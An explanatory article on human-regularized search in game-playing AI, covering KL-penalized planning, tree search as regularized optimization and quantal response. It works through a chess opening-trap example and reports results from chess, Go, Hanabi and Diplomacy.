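# Human-regularized search and game AI built to play at human strength

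## Why strong play and humanlike play come apart

Human-regularized search is a family of methods that penalize a game-playing program, as it plans ahead, for choosing moves that people would be unlikely to make. Related research trains programs to play no better or worse than a person with a given rating. Most of the research uses chess, Go, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the strategy game Diplomacy, which have fixed rules, clear results and records of human play.

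Human-regularized search and game AI built to play at human strength both start from the same problem. The strongest programs play in ways that people find hard to follow, but programs that copy people faithfully tend to be weaker than the best of the people they copy.

### The parts of a game-playing program

In a chess position from a well-known opening trap (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6), Black's bishop pins White's knight to the queen. If the knight moves, the bishop can take the queen. White might castle, push a pawn to chase the bishop away, or take a black pawn with the knight anyway. The knight move is the best of the three, though it looks like a blunder. If Black takes the queen, White gives checkmate two moves later, and if Black doesn't, White comes out at least a pawn ahead.

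A *policy* assigns a probability to each available move in each situation. For example, a policy describing beginners might give castling 60%, a pawn push 30% and a knight capture 10% in one chess position. An *imitation policy* comes from training a neural network only to predict the moves people made, which is called *behaviour cloning*. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the result a player can expect from a position. A crude one would predict a loss for White just after Black takes White's queen.

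*Search*, or planning, means looking ahead at possible continuations before choosing a move. Here it would follow the line two moves further, reach checkmate and correct the forecast. Many of the programs discussed below use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations by repeated simulations. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy rates as likely but earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the value function estimates the position's value, and the program averages that estimate into the score of every move along the path. The more simulations pass through a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

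*Elo ratings* measure playing strength so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If the stronger player is rated d points higher, their expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 75%. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2*, a paper on a chess model that imitates people, that some players on the chess site Lichess are 2,600 points apart.

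Researchers often use the *KL divergence* to measure how far a program's play is from human play. For a program's policy π and a reference policy τ, it is the sum over all moves of π(move) × ln(π(move)/τ(move)), measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. In the toy position, a program that always castles is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.5 nats from the beginners, and one that always takes with the knight is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats away. A program that castles 40% of the time, pushes the pawn 30% and takes with the knight 30% is only about 0.17 nats away, even though it plays the winning knight capture three times as often as the beginners do.

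### How often a program finds the human move

The most common measure of human likeness is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a model's most probable move is the one the human played. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured it in chess on nine test sets of roughly 500,000 positions each, one for every 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900. They dropped the first ten turns of each game to exclude most memorized openings. They also dropped all moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, who may be moving more or less at random.

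No model can score 100% on this. In the toy position, even a model with all three probabilities exactly right gets only one guess, and its best guess, castling, is right six times in ten. Over a whole test set, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of players who would choose the most popular move in each position. Tang and colleagues put it "far below 100%", since even the same player will not always repeat a choice in the same position. The exact figure is hard to estimate because most middlegame positions occur only once and nobody can poll a thousand players on each.

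The ceiling on accuracy also varies a lot with the kind of move. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced the chess model Allie and reports that its policy is 55.7% accurate over all moves, 74.3% for castling and 92.0% for threefold repetition (repeating a position a third time, which allows a draw).

How well a model predicts human moves also depends on what information it gets. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) gave a chess model the last 20 moves of the game, which raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a version that saw only the current board. Clock information added another 2.4 points. So some of what looks like randomness in human play comes from context the model lacks. Otter's first guess was right 55.2% of the time, but the human move was among its top five guesses 91.0% of the time, which suggests that its wrong first guesses are usually plausible moves.

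The best result as of 2026 is not much higher. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that their model Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The original Maia models of 2020 score 51.6% on the same positions. These gains are larger than they look because the usable part of the scale is narrow. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Leela, a very strong engine not trained to predict human moves, still matched up to 44.5% of them, against 53.3% for Maia-2.

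Move-matching accuracy also doesn't measure whether a program varies its moves as people do. A program that always castles in the toy position scores the same 60% as a perfect model of the beginners, although it never plays the other two moves. So a difference of a few points in accuracy doesn't show how human a program will seem over a whole game.

### Two recipes and their failings

The first recipe combines search with *self-play*, which means training a system on games against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the clearest example, a Go program called AlphaGo Zero that started from random moves. The program ran 1,600 MCTS simulations at every turn. The researchers then trained the network's policy to match the moves the search preferred and its value function to predict the winner. A better network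 improved the search, which produced better training data. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The same researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. On professional games, it matched 54.3% of moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play. I'm a little cautious about that reading, since the self-play network still matched about half of the professionals' moves. The difference in strength comes from the positions where the two kinds of player choose different moves.

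Making a strong chess engine weaker does not make it play more like a human. A weakened engine loses about as often as a weak human does, but it makes different mistakes. Chess sites have long created easier opponents by limiting how many moves ahead an engine looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested fifteen such versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, and found that they matched human moves between 33% and 41% of the time. The version that searched deepest matched best overall, even for fairly weak players, and every version matched strong players more often than weak ones. Leela, another engine, matched human moves at most 46% of the time.

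The second approach, imitation, predicts human moves better. The Maia models, trained on human games and using no search, reached about 53% accuracy in the same tests. However, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the strongest Maia model appears to play below the level of the 1900-rated players it copies, except in bullet games, where players have almost no time to think and rely on intuition. When the weakest models mostly play their top choice, they seem to outperform the players they imitate, probably because averaging over many people removes each person's idiosyncratic blunders.

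The bullet exception points to the likely cause. A strong player in the trap position takes the pawn because they have calculated the mate. An imitation policy is trained on the move but not the calculation behind it, so it reproduces something like the player's first instinct. To predict the capture, it must identify the position by its pattern of pieces as one of the rare ones where giving up the queen works.

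But that can't be the whole explanation. Without any look-ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion. A network can evidently learn much of what search would find if its training examples come from a deep search. Human games are noisier training data, and they include the players' mistakes. Still, adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185, so look-ahead also matters a great deal.

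### Who needs both at once

The difference between strong and humanlike play matters when people have to learn from a program, enjoy playing it or work alongside it, but not when the program only has to win. Tang and colleagues point out that learners can easily see how a near-perfect engine's move would have improved on theirs, but find it hard to see how they could realistically have found it. As engines became stronger than people, games against them also became less fun and less instructive. The usual way of weakening engines made the games fair again but didn't make the engines play like humans. AI teammates and drivers have to meet a stricter standard of humanlike behavior, because other people will act on their predictions of what the system is about to do.

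The difference also matters to AI safety researchers. If the training works, an imitation policy makes each choice roughly as often as people do, so its behaviour stays within a range that people already understand. This is reassuring, but it also limits the policy's ability, and Silver and colleagues warned that human data may "impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it. Search is one way to exceed that ceiling. If people play a move 10% of the time but looking ahead shows that it wins, a program that uses search can play it far more often.

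Ordinary search and self-play don't limit how far a program's play can move from human play. The original AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then from playing itself. In its second game against Lee Sedol it played Move 37, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000. A program that always plays a move to which the human reference gives that probability is 9.2 nats away from the reference. Google DeepMind (2017) presented the final break with human data as an advantage, describing AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and in Go it clearly was one. The question behind human-regularized search is whether a system can gain much of that strength while staying measurably close to human behaviour.

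### Why cooperation requires human data

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in such games, sound self-play methods converge to a strategy that will not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not depend on how people play.

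The guarantee no longer holds when a game involves cooperation. Everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Everyone driving on the right is another, but mixing the two causes crashes. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. Self-play will find some convention, but nothing steers it towards the one that people use.

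They showed this in a small simulated traffic game, in which ten agents had to reach their goals on a grid of roads. In some training runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents that drove on the other side.

More computing power doesn't make an agent play more like a human, because humanlike play depends on facts about people that the rules of the game don't contain. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, because agents that invent their own way of communicating from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom about who goes first, however efficient its own solution might be. In Diplomacy, agents trained by unanchored self-play drifted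 away from human play.

A small amount of human data can be enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich added to self-play a reward for agreeing with a few recorded actions from the group their agent was about to join. The records were too few to learn a good policy by imitation alone, but enough to steer training towards the right convention. The method assumes that the group is already playing some equilibrium, which real people may do only roughly. Other researchers have tried to build human-compatible agents with no human data at all. Bakhtin and colleagues write that these attempts have had some success in simplified settings but have not yet produced results competitive with people in large cooperative games.

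### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy mixes rivalry and cooperation more thoroughly than any of the other games here. Seven players compete on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Everyone starts with three or four centres and the same number of military units. On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, convoy another unit across water, or support another unit's hold or move. Players can support anyone's units, including a rival's, and winning without such help is close to impossible. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with four units has about 26⁴, or 457,000, combinations to choose from, before considering what the other six players might do. Many games end in a draw, which studies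 of AI agents mostly score by sum of squares: each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%, so a lead of a few centres can raise a player's score considerably even without a win. In the *no-press* version, players exchange no messages and can propose an alliance only by making a move that the other player will recognize as an offer.

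## The penalty for departing from human play

Human-regularized search starts with an imitation policy and keeps that policy fixed as a reference, the *anchor policy* τ. The program then looks for a policy π of its own that maximizes

expected value of π − λ × KL(π‖τ).

The expected value is the average of Q(a) over the moves π might play, where Q(a) is the estimated result after move a. KL(π‖τ) is the KL divergence of π from τ, and λ, the *anchor strength*, is the penalty per nat of divergence. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, then at λ = 0.1 a policy that diverges from the anchor by one nat scores better overall only if its expected value exceeds the anchor's by more than 0.1.

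Jacob and colleagues used this objective for Diplomacy in an algorithm called piKL-hedge, and *piKL* has become the name for a family of planners that share the objective. The order of the two policies inside the KL matters. KL(π‖τ) rises steeply when a program plays moves that people avoid, and much less when it gives up moves that people like. In the chess position from the opening trap, where the imaginary beginners castle 60% of the time, a program that never castled but kept their other moves in proportion would be only 0.92 nats away from them. A program that always played some one-in-a-thousand move would be 6.9 nats away. (Monte Carlo tree search implicitly uses the opposite order, though Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical.)

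### Solving for the best policy

For a single decision, where Q(a) is a fixed number for each move, the best policy has an exact formula. Written out in full, the objective is

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

with both sums running over all available moves. Since Q(a) equals λ ln exp(Q(a)/λ), the two sums combine into

−λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / (τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ))].

The quantity τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) would be a policy if it added up to 1 over all moves. Call its actual total Z and divide by it:

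π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z.

Substituting π\* turns the objective into

λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the only policy that reaches the maximum.

The result is much older than its use in games. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through several fields. Physicists know π\* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it independently in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses it to train language-model agents. The anchor there is the version of the model that generated the training data, rather than human behaviour.

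Dymetman also proves that any other policy with the same expected value as π\* is further from τ. Varying λ therefore gives the best available trade-offs between value and closeness to human play, as long as KL is the right measure of closeness and Q is accurate.

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. Dividing π\*(a) by π\*(b) cancels Z and leaves

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

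The program multiplies the human odds between two moves by a factor that depends on how much better one move is. An advantage of λ multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and one of 2.3λ by about ten. As Bakhtin and colleagues point out in their work on no-press Diplomacy, this assumes an exponential relation between a move's value and its likelihood, which real players may not follow.

When λ is very large, all these factors are close to 1 and the program plays like the anchor. When λ is close to zero, the program almost always plays the move with the highest value. If several moves tie for best, the program chooses among them in the same proportions as humans do, however small λ gets.

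### The three-move example

Suppose a value function puts White's expected score in the trap position at 0.50 for castling, 0.55 for the pawn push and 0.70 for the knight capture. The beginners play these moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so playing as they do gives White an expected score of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.535.

Only differences in value matter, so we can subtract 0.50 from each to simplify the arithmetic. At λ = 0.1 the exponents are then 0, 0.5 and 2, and the factors are 1, 1.649 and 7.389. Multiplying by the human probabilities gives 0.600, 0.495 and 0.739, which add up to 1.834. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.327, 0.270 and 0.403.

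The new expected value is 0.327 × 0.50 + 0.270 × 0.55 + 0.403 × 0.70 = 0.594. The divergence is 0.327 × ln(0.327/0.6) + 0.270 × ln(0.270/0.3) + 0.403 × ln(0.403/0.1), or −0.198 − 0.029 + 0.562 = 0.335 nats.

At λ = 1 the factors are 1, 1.05 and 1.22, so not much changes. At λ = 0.01 they are 1, 148 and about 485 million, and the program plays a move other than the knight capture less than once in a million games.

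| λ | Castle | Pawn push | Knight capture | Expected value | KL from human play (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.535 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.304 | 0.118 | 0.539 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.327 | 0.270 | 0.403 | 0.594 | 0.335 |
| 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.794 | 0.665 | 1.367 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.700 | 2.303 |

The first steps away from human play gain the most value per nat of divergence. Going from the anchor to λ = 0.1 gains 0.059 of expected value for a third of a nat, while going from λ = 0.05 to λ = 0.01 gains only 0.035 for almost a full nat. This pattern holds for any set of moves and values, because the rate at which expected value rises per extra nat is λ, and λ falls as the program moves away from the anchor. That is the main theoretical reason to hope that a program can become a good deal stronger while staying fairly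 close to human play.

These figures assume that the program draws its move at random from π\*. Some programs instead always play the most likely move under π\*, the one with the highest Q(a) + λ ln τ(a). Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that this greedy version works better in practice in fully cooperative games, where a player doesn't need to be unpredictable. Cicero, the Diplomacy agent presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues), also chose its moves this way, with λ = 0.003.

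The greedy version can end up much further from the anchor. In the trap position, it always castles when λ is above about 0.11 and always takes with the knight when λ is below that. At λ = 0.1 it is therefore 2.3 nats from the beginners' play, whereas sampling from π\* would be 0.335 nats away. The greedy version still accounts for which moves people find natural, but it no longer varies its play as they do.

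### How much better a rare move has to be

A move that people hardly ever play must be better than the alternatives before the program will play it often. Suppose people play the move with probability τ and the other moves all have the same value. The program plays it half the time when exp(advantage/λ), where the advantage is how much better the move is than the others, equals the human odds against it, (1 − τ)/τ. The advantage must therefore be λ ln((1 − τ)/τ), which is very close to λ ln(1/τ) when τ is small.

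For a one-in-a-thousand move, ln(1/τ) is about 6.9. At λ = 0.1, the move has to be about 0.69 better than the alternatives to have even odds of being played, which is a large advantage when a draw counts 0.5 and a win counts 1. Even if the move turned a certain draw into a certain win, the program would play it only about 13% of the time. At λ = 0.01, an advantage of 0.069 is enough for even odds.

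Each tenfold drop in the probability that a human would play a move adds 2.3λ to its handicap. AlphaGo's Move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, would need an advantage of 0.92 at λ = 0.1, nearly the full range from a certain loss to a certain win. A strong anchor therefore suppresses brilliant moves along with strange ones, unless people sometimes find the brilliant ones too.

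The penalty lowers the expected value of π\* by at most λ ln(1/τ) compared with always playing the best move. This is because always playing the best move would score that move's value minus λ ln(1/τ) on the objective, and π\* scores at least as high. In the trap position at λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23 and the actual loss is 0.106.

If a move's human probability is exactly zero, the formula multiplies by zero, so the penalty is infinite and the program never plays the move, however good it is. Neural networks usually give every legal move at least a small probability, so in practice the zeros tend to come from shortcuts. In Diplomacy, where there are far too many combinations of orders to compare, Jacob and colleagues sampled up to 30 of the most likely combinations for each player from the imitation policy and searched only those. The program could not choose any other combination, even with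 λ set to zero, so the "unregularized" search in their comparisons was already partly tied to human play.

### What counts as a large λ

How strong a penalty a λ of 0.1 imposes depends on the scale of the values. Q and λ enter the formula only as the ratio Q/λ, so someone who switches from scores between 0 and 1 to percentages has to multiply λ by 100 to get the same policy. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the policy.

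Values of λ are hard to compare across games because games use different scoring scales. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, and Jacob and colleagues reported results for λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001. A Hanabi team can score up to 25 points, and Hu and colleagues used values of λ from 1 to 10 to model players of different skill. On a scale from 0 to 1, those values would be 0.04 to 0.4.

Even that conversion is rough, because the effect of λ depends on the gap in value between the moves available in a position. If the best and worst moves differ by 0.01, then λ = 0.1 changes the odds between any two of them by at most 11%, and the program plays almost exactly as people do. If one move loses half a point, the same λ cuts its odds by a factor of 148. A fixed λ therefore leaves human habits mostly alone where the moves are close in value and corrects them where a mistake would lose a lot. Hu and colleagues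 used this deliberately in one stage of training, for which they suggested a smaller λ, mainly to settle near-ties in favour of what people would do.

### Errors in the value function

All the calculations so far assume that Q is correct. If the value function overrates one move by ε, the move's odds go up by a factor of exp(ε/λ). An error of 0.05 raises the odds by 5% at λ = 1 and by 65% at λ = 0.1, and multiplies them by 148 at λ = 0.01.

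Suppose the value function doesn't account for a defence, and the knight capture is really worth 0.45, not 0.70. The beginners' own play is then worth 0.510. At λ = 0.1, the program's play has an estimated value of 0.594 but a true value of 0.493, so planning has made it worse than the beginners' play. At λ = 0.01, the estimated value is 0.70 and the true value is 0.45. π\* can never do worse than the anchor according to the program's own estimates, but it can do worse in actual play when those estimates are wrong.

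This kind of error is also more likely than it might look, because a program that compares many moves and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick moves that it overrates. The anchor gives some protection, since the program has to overrate a very rare move by roughly λ ln(1/τ) before it plays the move often. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in Hanabi. A program that trains with a fixed model of a human partner may find odd actions that happen to make the model play slightly better but would not work with real people. They argue that the program should favor what humans tend to do over a slightly higher estimated return.

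If Q were perfect, the penalty could only reduce the expected value of a single decision. So when a program plays better with the penalty than without it, its value estimates were probably wrong somewhere, perhaps because they relied on bad predictions of the other players. For this reason, even someone who cares only about winning may want a λ above zero.

The anchor also has errors, and they are probably worst for rare moves, because the training data contain few examples of them. If the network assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a move that humans play 1 time in 1,000, then at λ = 0.1 the mistake has the same effect as underestimating the move's value by 0.23.

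### Quantal response: the same formula without human data

If the anchor τ gives each of k moves the same probability, 1/k, then KL(π‖τ) equals ln k − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The penalty then favours more random policies regardless of how people play, and the solution π\*(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ).

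Economists call this the logit rule. It is the most common version of *quantal response*, a model of imperfect choice that McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain that it is appealing because every action has some chance of being chosen and serious errors are rarer than minor ones. Their λ is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a large λ in the economics literature means nearly perfect play.

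The "equilibrium" part is needed because the value of a choice often depends on what other players do, and they choose imperfectly too. Goeree and colleagues give an example with two locations. The first pays V − p, where p is the probability that a player picks it, so its payoff falls as more players choose it. The second always pays 0.5. If V is 1.5, perfectly rational players should all choose the first. Under the logit rule, p sets the payoffs, and the rule applied to those payoffs must give the same p. The solution is p ≈ 0.66 at λ = 0.5 and p ≈ 0.84 at λ = 0.1 (with λ as defined here), and p approaches 1 as λ goes to zero. McKelvey and Palfrey proved more generally that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, though only some Nash equilibria are approached this way.

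Jacob and colleagues describe their method as a generalization of quantal response that adds human knowledge about which moves are likely. The trap position shows why that knowledge is useful. With a uniform anchor, which makes the model pure quantal response, and λ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.10 for castling, 0.16 for the pawn push and 0.74 for the knight capture, which only a tenth of beginners play. Pure quantal response also gives any two moves of equal value the same probability, even if one is a natural developing move and the other a pointless rook move.

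Another interpretation treats the penalty as the effort of thinking. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) models people as trading expected utility against the effort of processing information, which it measures with the same kind of divergence. In this view, the anchor is what a player would do on instinct, and a small λ describes someone with plenty of time to think. This fits chess, where pure imitation comes closest to players' real strength in bullet games. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because many other theories of thinking would also predict that imitation works best when people have no time to calculate.

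Goeree and colleagues also answer the objection that quantal response can explain any behaviour, and so predicts nothing, if the errors attached to different actions can follow any distribution. They reply that researchers normally assume the errors are independent and identically distributed, which rules out most patterns of behaviour. A human anchor drops that restriction, because it adds a separate amount, λ ln τ(a), to the value of each move. These amounts come from a network trained on other games, so researchers can still test the predictions against human moves that the network has never seen.

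## Tree search guided by a human policy in chess and Go

The formula for π\* requires a value for every move, and in chess or Go a program estimates these values much better by looking ahead. Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead and also implicitly penalizes departures from the policy that guides it. If that policy imitates people, an ordinary game engine becomes a human-regularized planner without a new algorithm.

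### One simulation, step by step

For every move a in a position, the search tracks the policy's probability τ(a), the number of earlier simulations n(a) that tried the move, and their average result Q(a). Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c_puct × τ(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves and c_puct is a constant that the programmer chooses. This is the PUCT rule. The second term is the bonus for likely but rarely tried moves.

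Suppose that in the trap position, with c_puct = 1, eight simulations have tried castling, four the pawn push and four the knight capture, with average results of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The bonuses are 0.6 × 4/9 = 0.267, 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.240 and 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.080, so the totals are 0.767, 0.790 and 0.780. The next simulation therefore follows the pawn push. The same rule then picks Black's reply, with Q measured from Black's side.

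When the simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree, and the network supplies a policy and a value estimate for it. If the value estimate is 0.65 for White, the average for the pawn push rises from 0.55 to 0.57. But the move's bonus falls to 0.206, which brings its total to 0.776. That is below the knight capture's 0.782, so the next simulation tries the knight capture.

Each simulation adds only one position to the tree. The checkmate comes four half-moves after the knight capture, so the search can't reach it before its fifth simulation through that move. Until then, the value function may rate the positions as little more than a lost queen, and the search may stop exploring the capture too early.

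When the simulations run out, the program either plays the most visited move or draws a move at random in proportion to the visits.

### Why visit counts approximate a penalized optimum

The inventors of the PUCT rule designed it by hand to balance promising moves against neglected ones. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that it also approximately solves an optimization problem. Let k be the number of available moves, and let π̂(a) = (1 + n(a))/(k + N) be a move's share of the visits, with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The PUCT score then becomes

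Q(a) + λ τ(a)/π̂(a), where λ = c_puct √N/(k + N).

Now consider a program that wants to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π).

If π(a) increases slightly, this objective changes at a rate of Q(a) + λ τ(a)/π(a), which has the same form as the PUCT score. So each simulation goes to the move where extra probability would raise the objective fastest. At the optimum, the scores of all moves equal the same number α, which gives

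π(a) = λ τ(a)/(α − Q(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Visit counts only approximate this solution. Grill and colleagues prove that, with k moves and N visits, no move's share of visits would differ from the optimum by more than (k − 1)/(k + N) if the optimum stayed fixed during the search. With three moves and 49 visits, that bound is less than 4 percentage points. With 30 moves and the same number of visits, it is 37 points, which guarantees very little. In a real search, the optimum also shifts as the values change.

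They also tested a version of the game-playing program MuZero that used the exact solution instead of visit counts. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the change helped a lot with 5 simulations per move but only slightly with 50.

### Longer searches weaken the anchor

When N is much larger than k, λ is approximately c_puct/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations halves the penalty. At AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move, λ is about c_puct/40, compared with c_puct/7 at 49 visits if k is ignored. To keep a longer search equally close to human play, c_puct has to rise in proportion to √N.

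The same relation holds at every position in the tree. Positions further down get fewer visits, so the anchor is stronger there. If the search has tried four continuations from a later position, λ there is about c_puct/2. The search therefore models both sides as playing fairly human moves a few moves ahead, and it can depart furthest from human play on the move it is about to make.

The main text of Jacob and colleagues' paper gives this relation differently, with a plus sign before the KL term and a weight proportional to c_puct√N. Taken literally, this version would reward a program for moving away from human play, and more so in longer searches. Their appendix gives the weight as c_puct√N/(k + N), which agrees with Grill and colleagues.

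### The two directions of the KL penalty

Tree search penalizes KL(τ‖π), whereas piKL penalizes KL(π‖τ). KL(τ‖π) averages over the moves people play, so it becomes infinite if the program gives zero probability to any move people sometimes choose. This penalty is heavier for dropping popular moves than for taking up unpopular ones.

In the trap position at λ = 0.1, the tree-search formula castles 27% of the time, pushes the pawn 18% and captures with the knight 55%, while piKL captures with the knight 40% of the time. At λ = 0.01, piKL almost always captures with the knight, but the tree-search formula still castles 3% of the time and pushes the pawn 2%.

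The difference is much larger for very rare moves. Suppose people play a move with probability τ and all the other moves have the same value. For the program to play the rare move half the time, α must exceed the rare move's value by 2λτ and the other moves' value by 2λ(1 − τ). The rare move must therefore be better by

2λ(1 − 2τ),

which is close to 2λ however rare the move is. Under piKL the required advantage is λ ln((1 − τ)/τ), which keeps growing as τ shrinks. For a 1-in-10,000 move such as AlphaGo's Move 37, the requirement at λ = 0.1 is 0.92 under piKL and only 0.20 under the tree-search penalty.

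But the search can't evaluate a move until it tries it. If an untried move starts with the same estimated value as the others, its bonus overtakes theirs only after about 1/τ simulations. The search would need about 10,000 simulations to try Move 37, and a search with 49 visits will usually ignore any move that fewer than about 2% of people play. A short search therefore excludes the moves for which the two penalties differ most.

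That may be part of why Jacob and colleagues, who used both directions, did not find the choice critical as long as they used some reasonable form of regularized search. Their Diplomacy planner also considered only moves that were likely under the imitation policy, so neither method gave very rare moves much probability.

### Search improves the prediction of human moves

Earlier studies disagreed about whether search helps predict human moves. Jacob and colleagues cite promising results in Go and in the card game Spades. But in chess, when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten simulations of tree search to their Maia models, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. More simulations made no difference, so the researchers left search out. The models' page, Maia Chess, still has instructions to run them with search disabled.

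Jacob and colleagues tried again with the same models, using 50 simulations per move and c_puct values from 10 down to 0.5. Maia1100, Maia1500 and Maia1900 each supplied both the policy and the value function for the search, and each predicted the moves of players in the 100-point rating band it was trained on. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. Even without search, the network matched the best earlier result on this collection, 57.7%.

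The table gives move-matching accuracy in per cent, with a standard error of about 0.1 or less.

| Model | No search | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go network | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

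Every model predicted human moves better with some search than with none, but accuracy fell when the anchor was too weak. The best setting for Maia1900 and the Go network was c_puct = 2. These searches scored a loss as −1 and a win as 1. If scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that setting corresponds to a λ of about 0.14.

The best gain was 0.2 points for the 1100-rated players, 0.5 for the 1500-rated players and 1.1 for the 1900-rated players. Stronger players probably calculate more, so adding search to the model does more to improve predictions of their moves. At the same setting, c_puct = 2, search helped most with the 1900-rated players and slightly hurt the predictions for the 1100-rated players.

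Search also helped the models more when they predicted players rated above the level the models had trained on. Adding search seems to change a model's play in roughly the direction that people's play changes as they improve.

Thinking time has a similar effect. For 1900-rated players, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player, 1.7 points in ten-minute games, and 2.2 points (with a standard error of about 0.6) in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. This supports the idea that imitation policies miss some of the calculation behind human moves, but only indirectly, because nobody observed what the players were calculating.

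Search improved the predicted probabilities as well as the model's first guess. Jacob and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the move the human played. They couldn't use the visit counts directly, because the search sometimes never visited the human's move, and a single probability of zero makes the average infinite. Instead, they used the formula from Grill and colleagues and set k to zero, because a Go position can have up to 362 moves and one extra visit for each would have far outnumbered the 49 real ones. For Maia1900, cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418, so the typical probability given to the human move rose by about 2%.

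Later results also show a gain from search, but it isn't always this large. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that search raised the chess model Allie's score from 55.7% to 55.9%.

### Why the earlier chess test found the opposite

According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia team used a standard engine's search parameters. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg don't list their settings, so it is hard to tell which setting caused the problem.

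In December 2019, the options page for Lc0, Leela's engine, listed a default c_puct of 3, which is within the range that later worked well for Maia1900. It also listed a default policy temperature of 2.2, which moves the policy's probabilities closer together before the search uses them. That would turn the beginners' 60%, 30% and 10% into about 46%, 34% and 20%. This helps an engine explore widely, but the search no longer starts from an accurate model of human play. If the Maia team kept the default temperature, I expect the flattening did more harm than the c_puct value.

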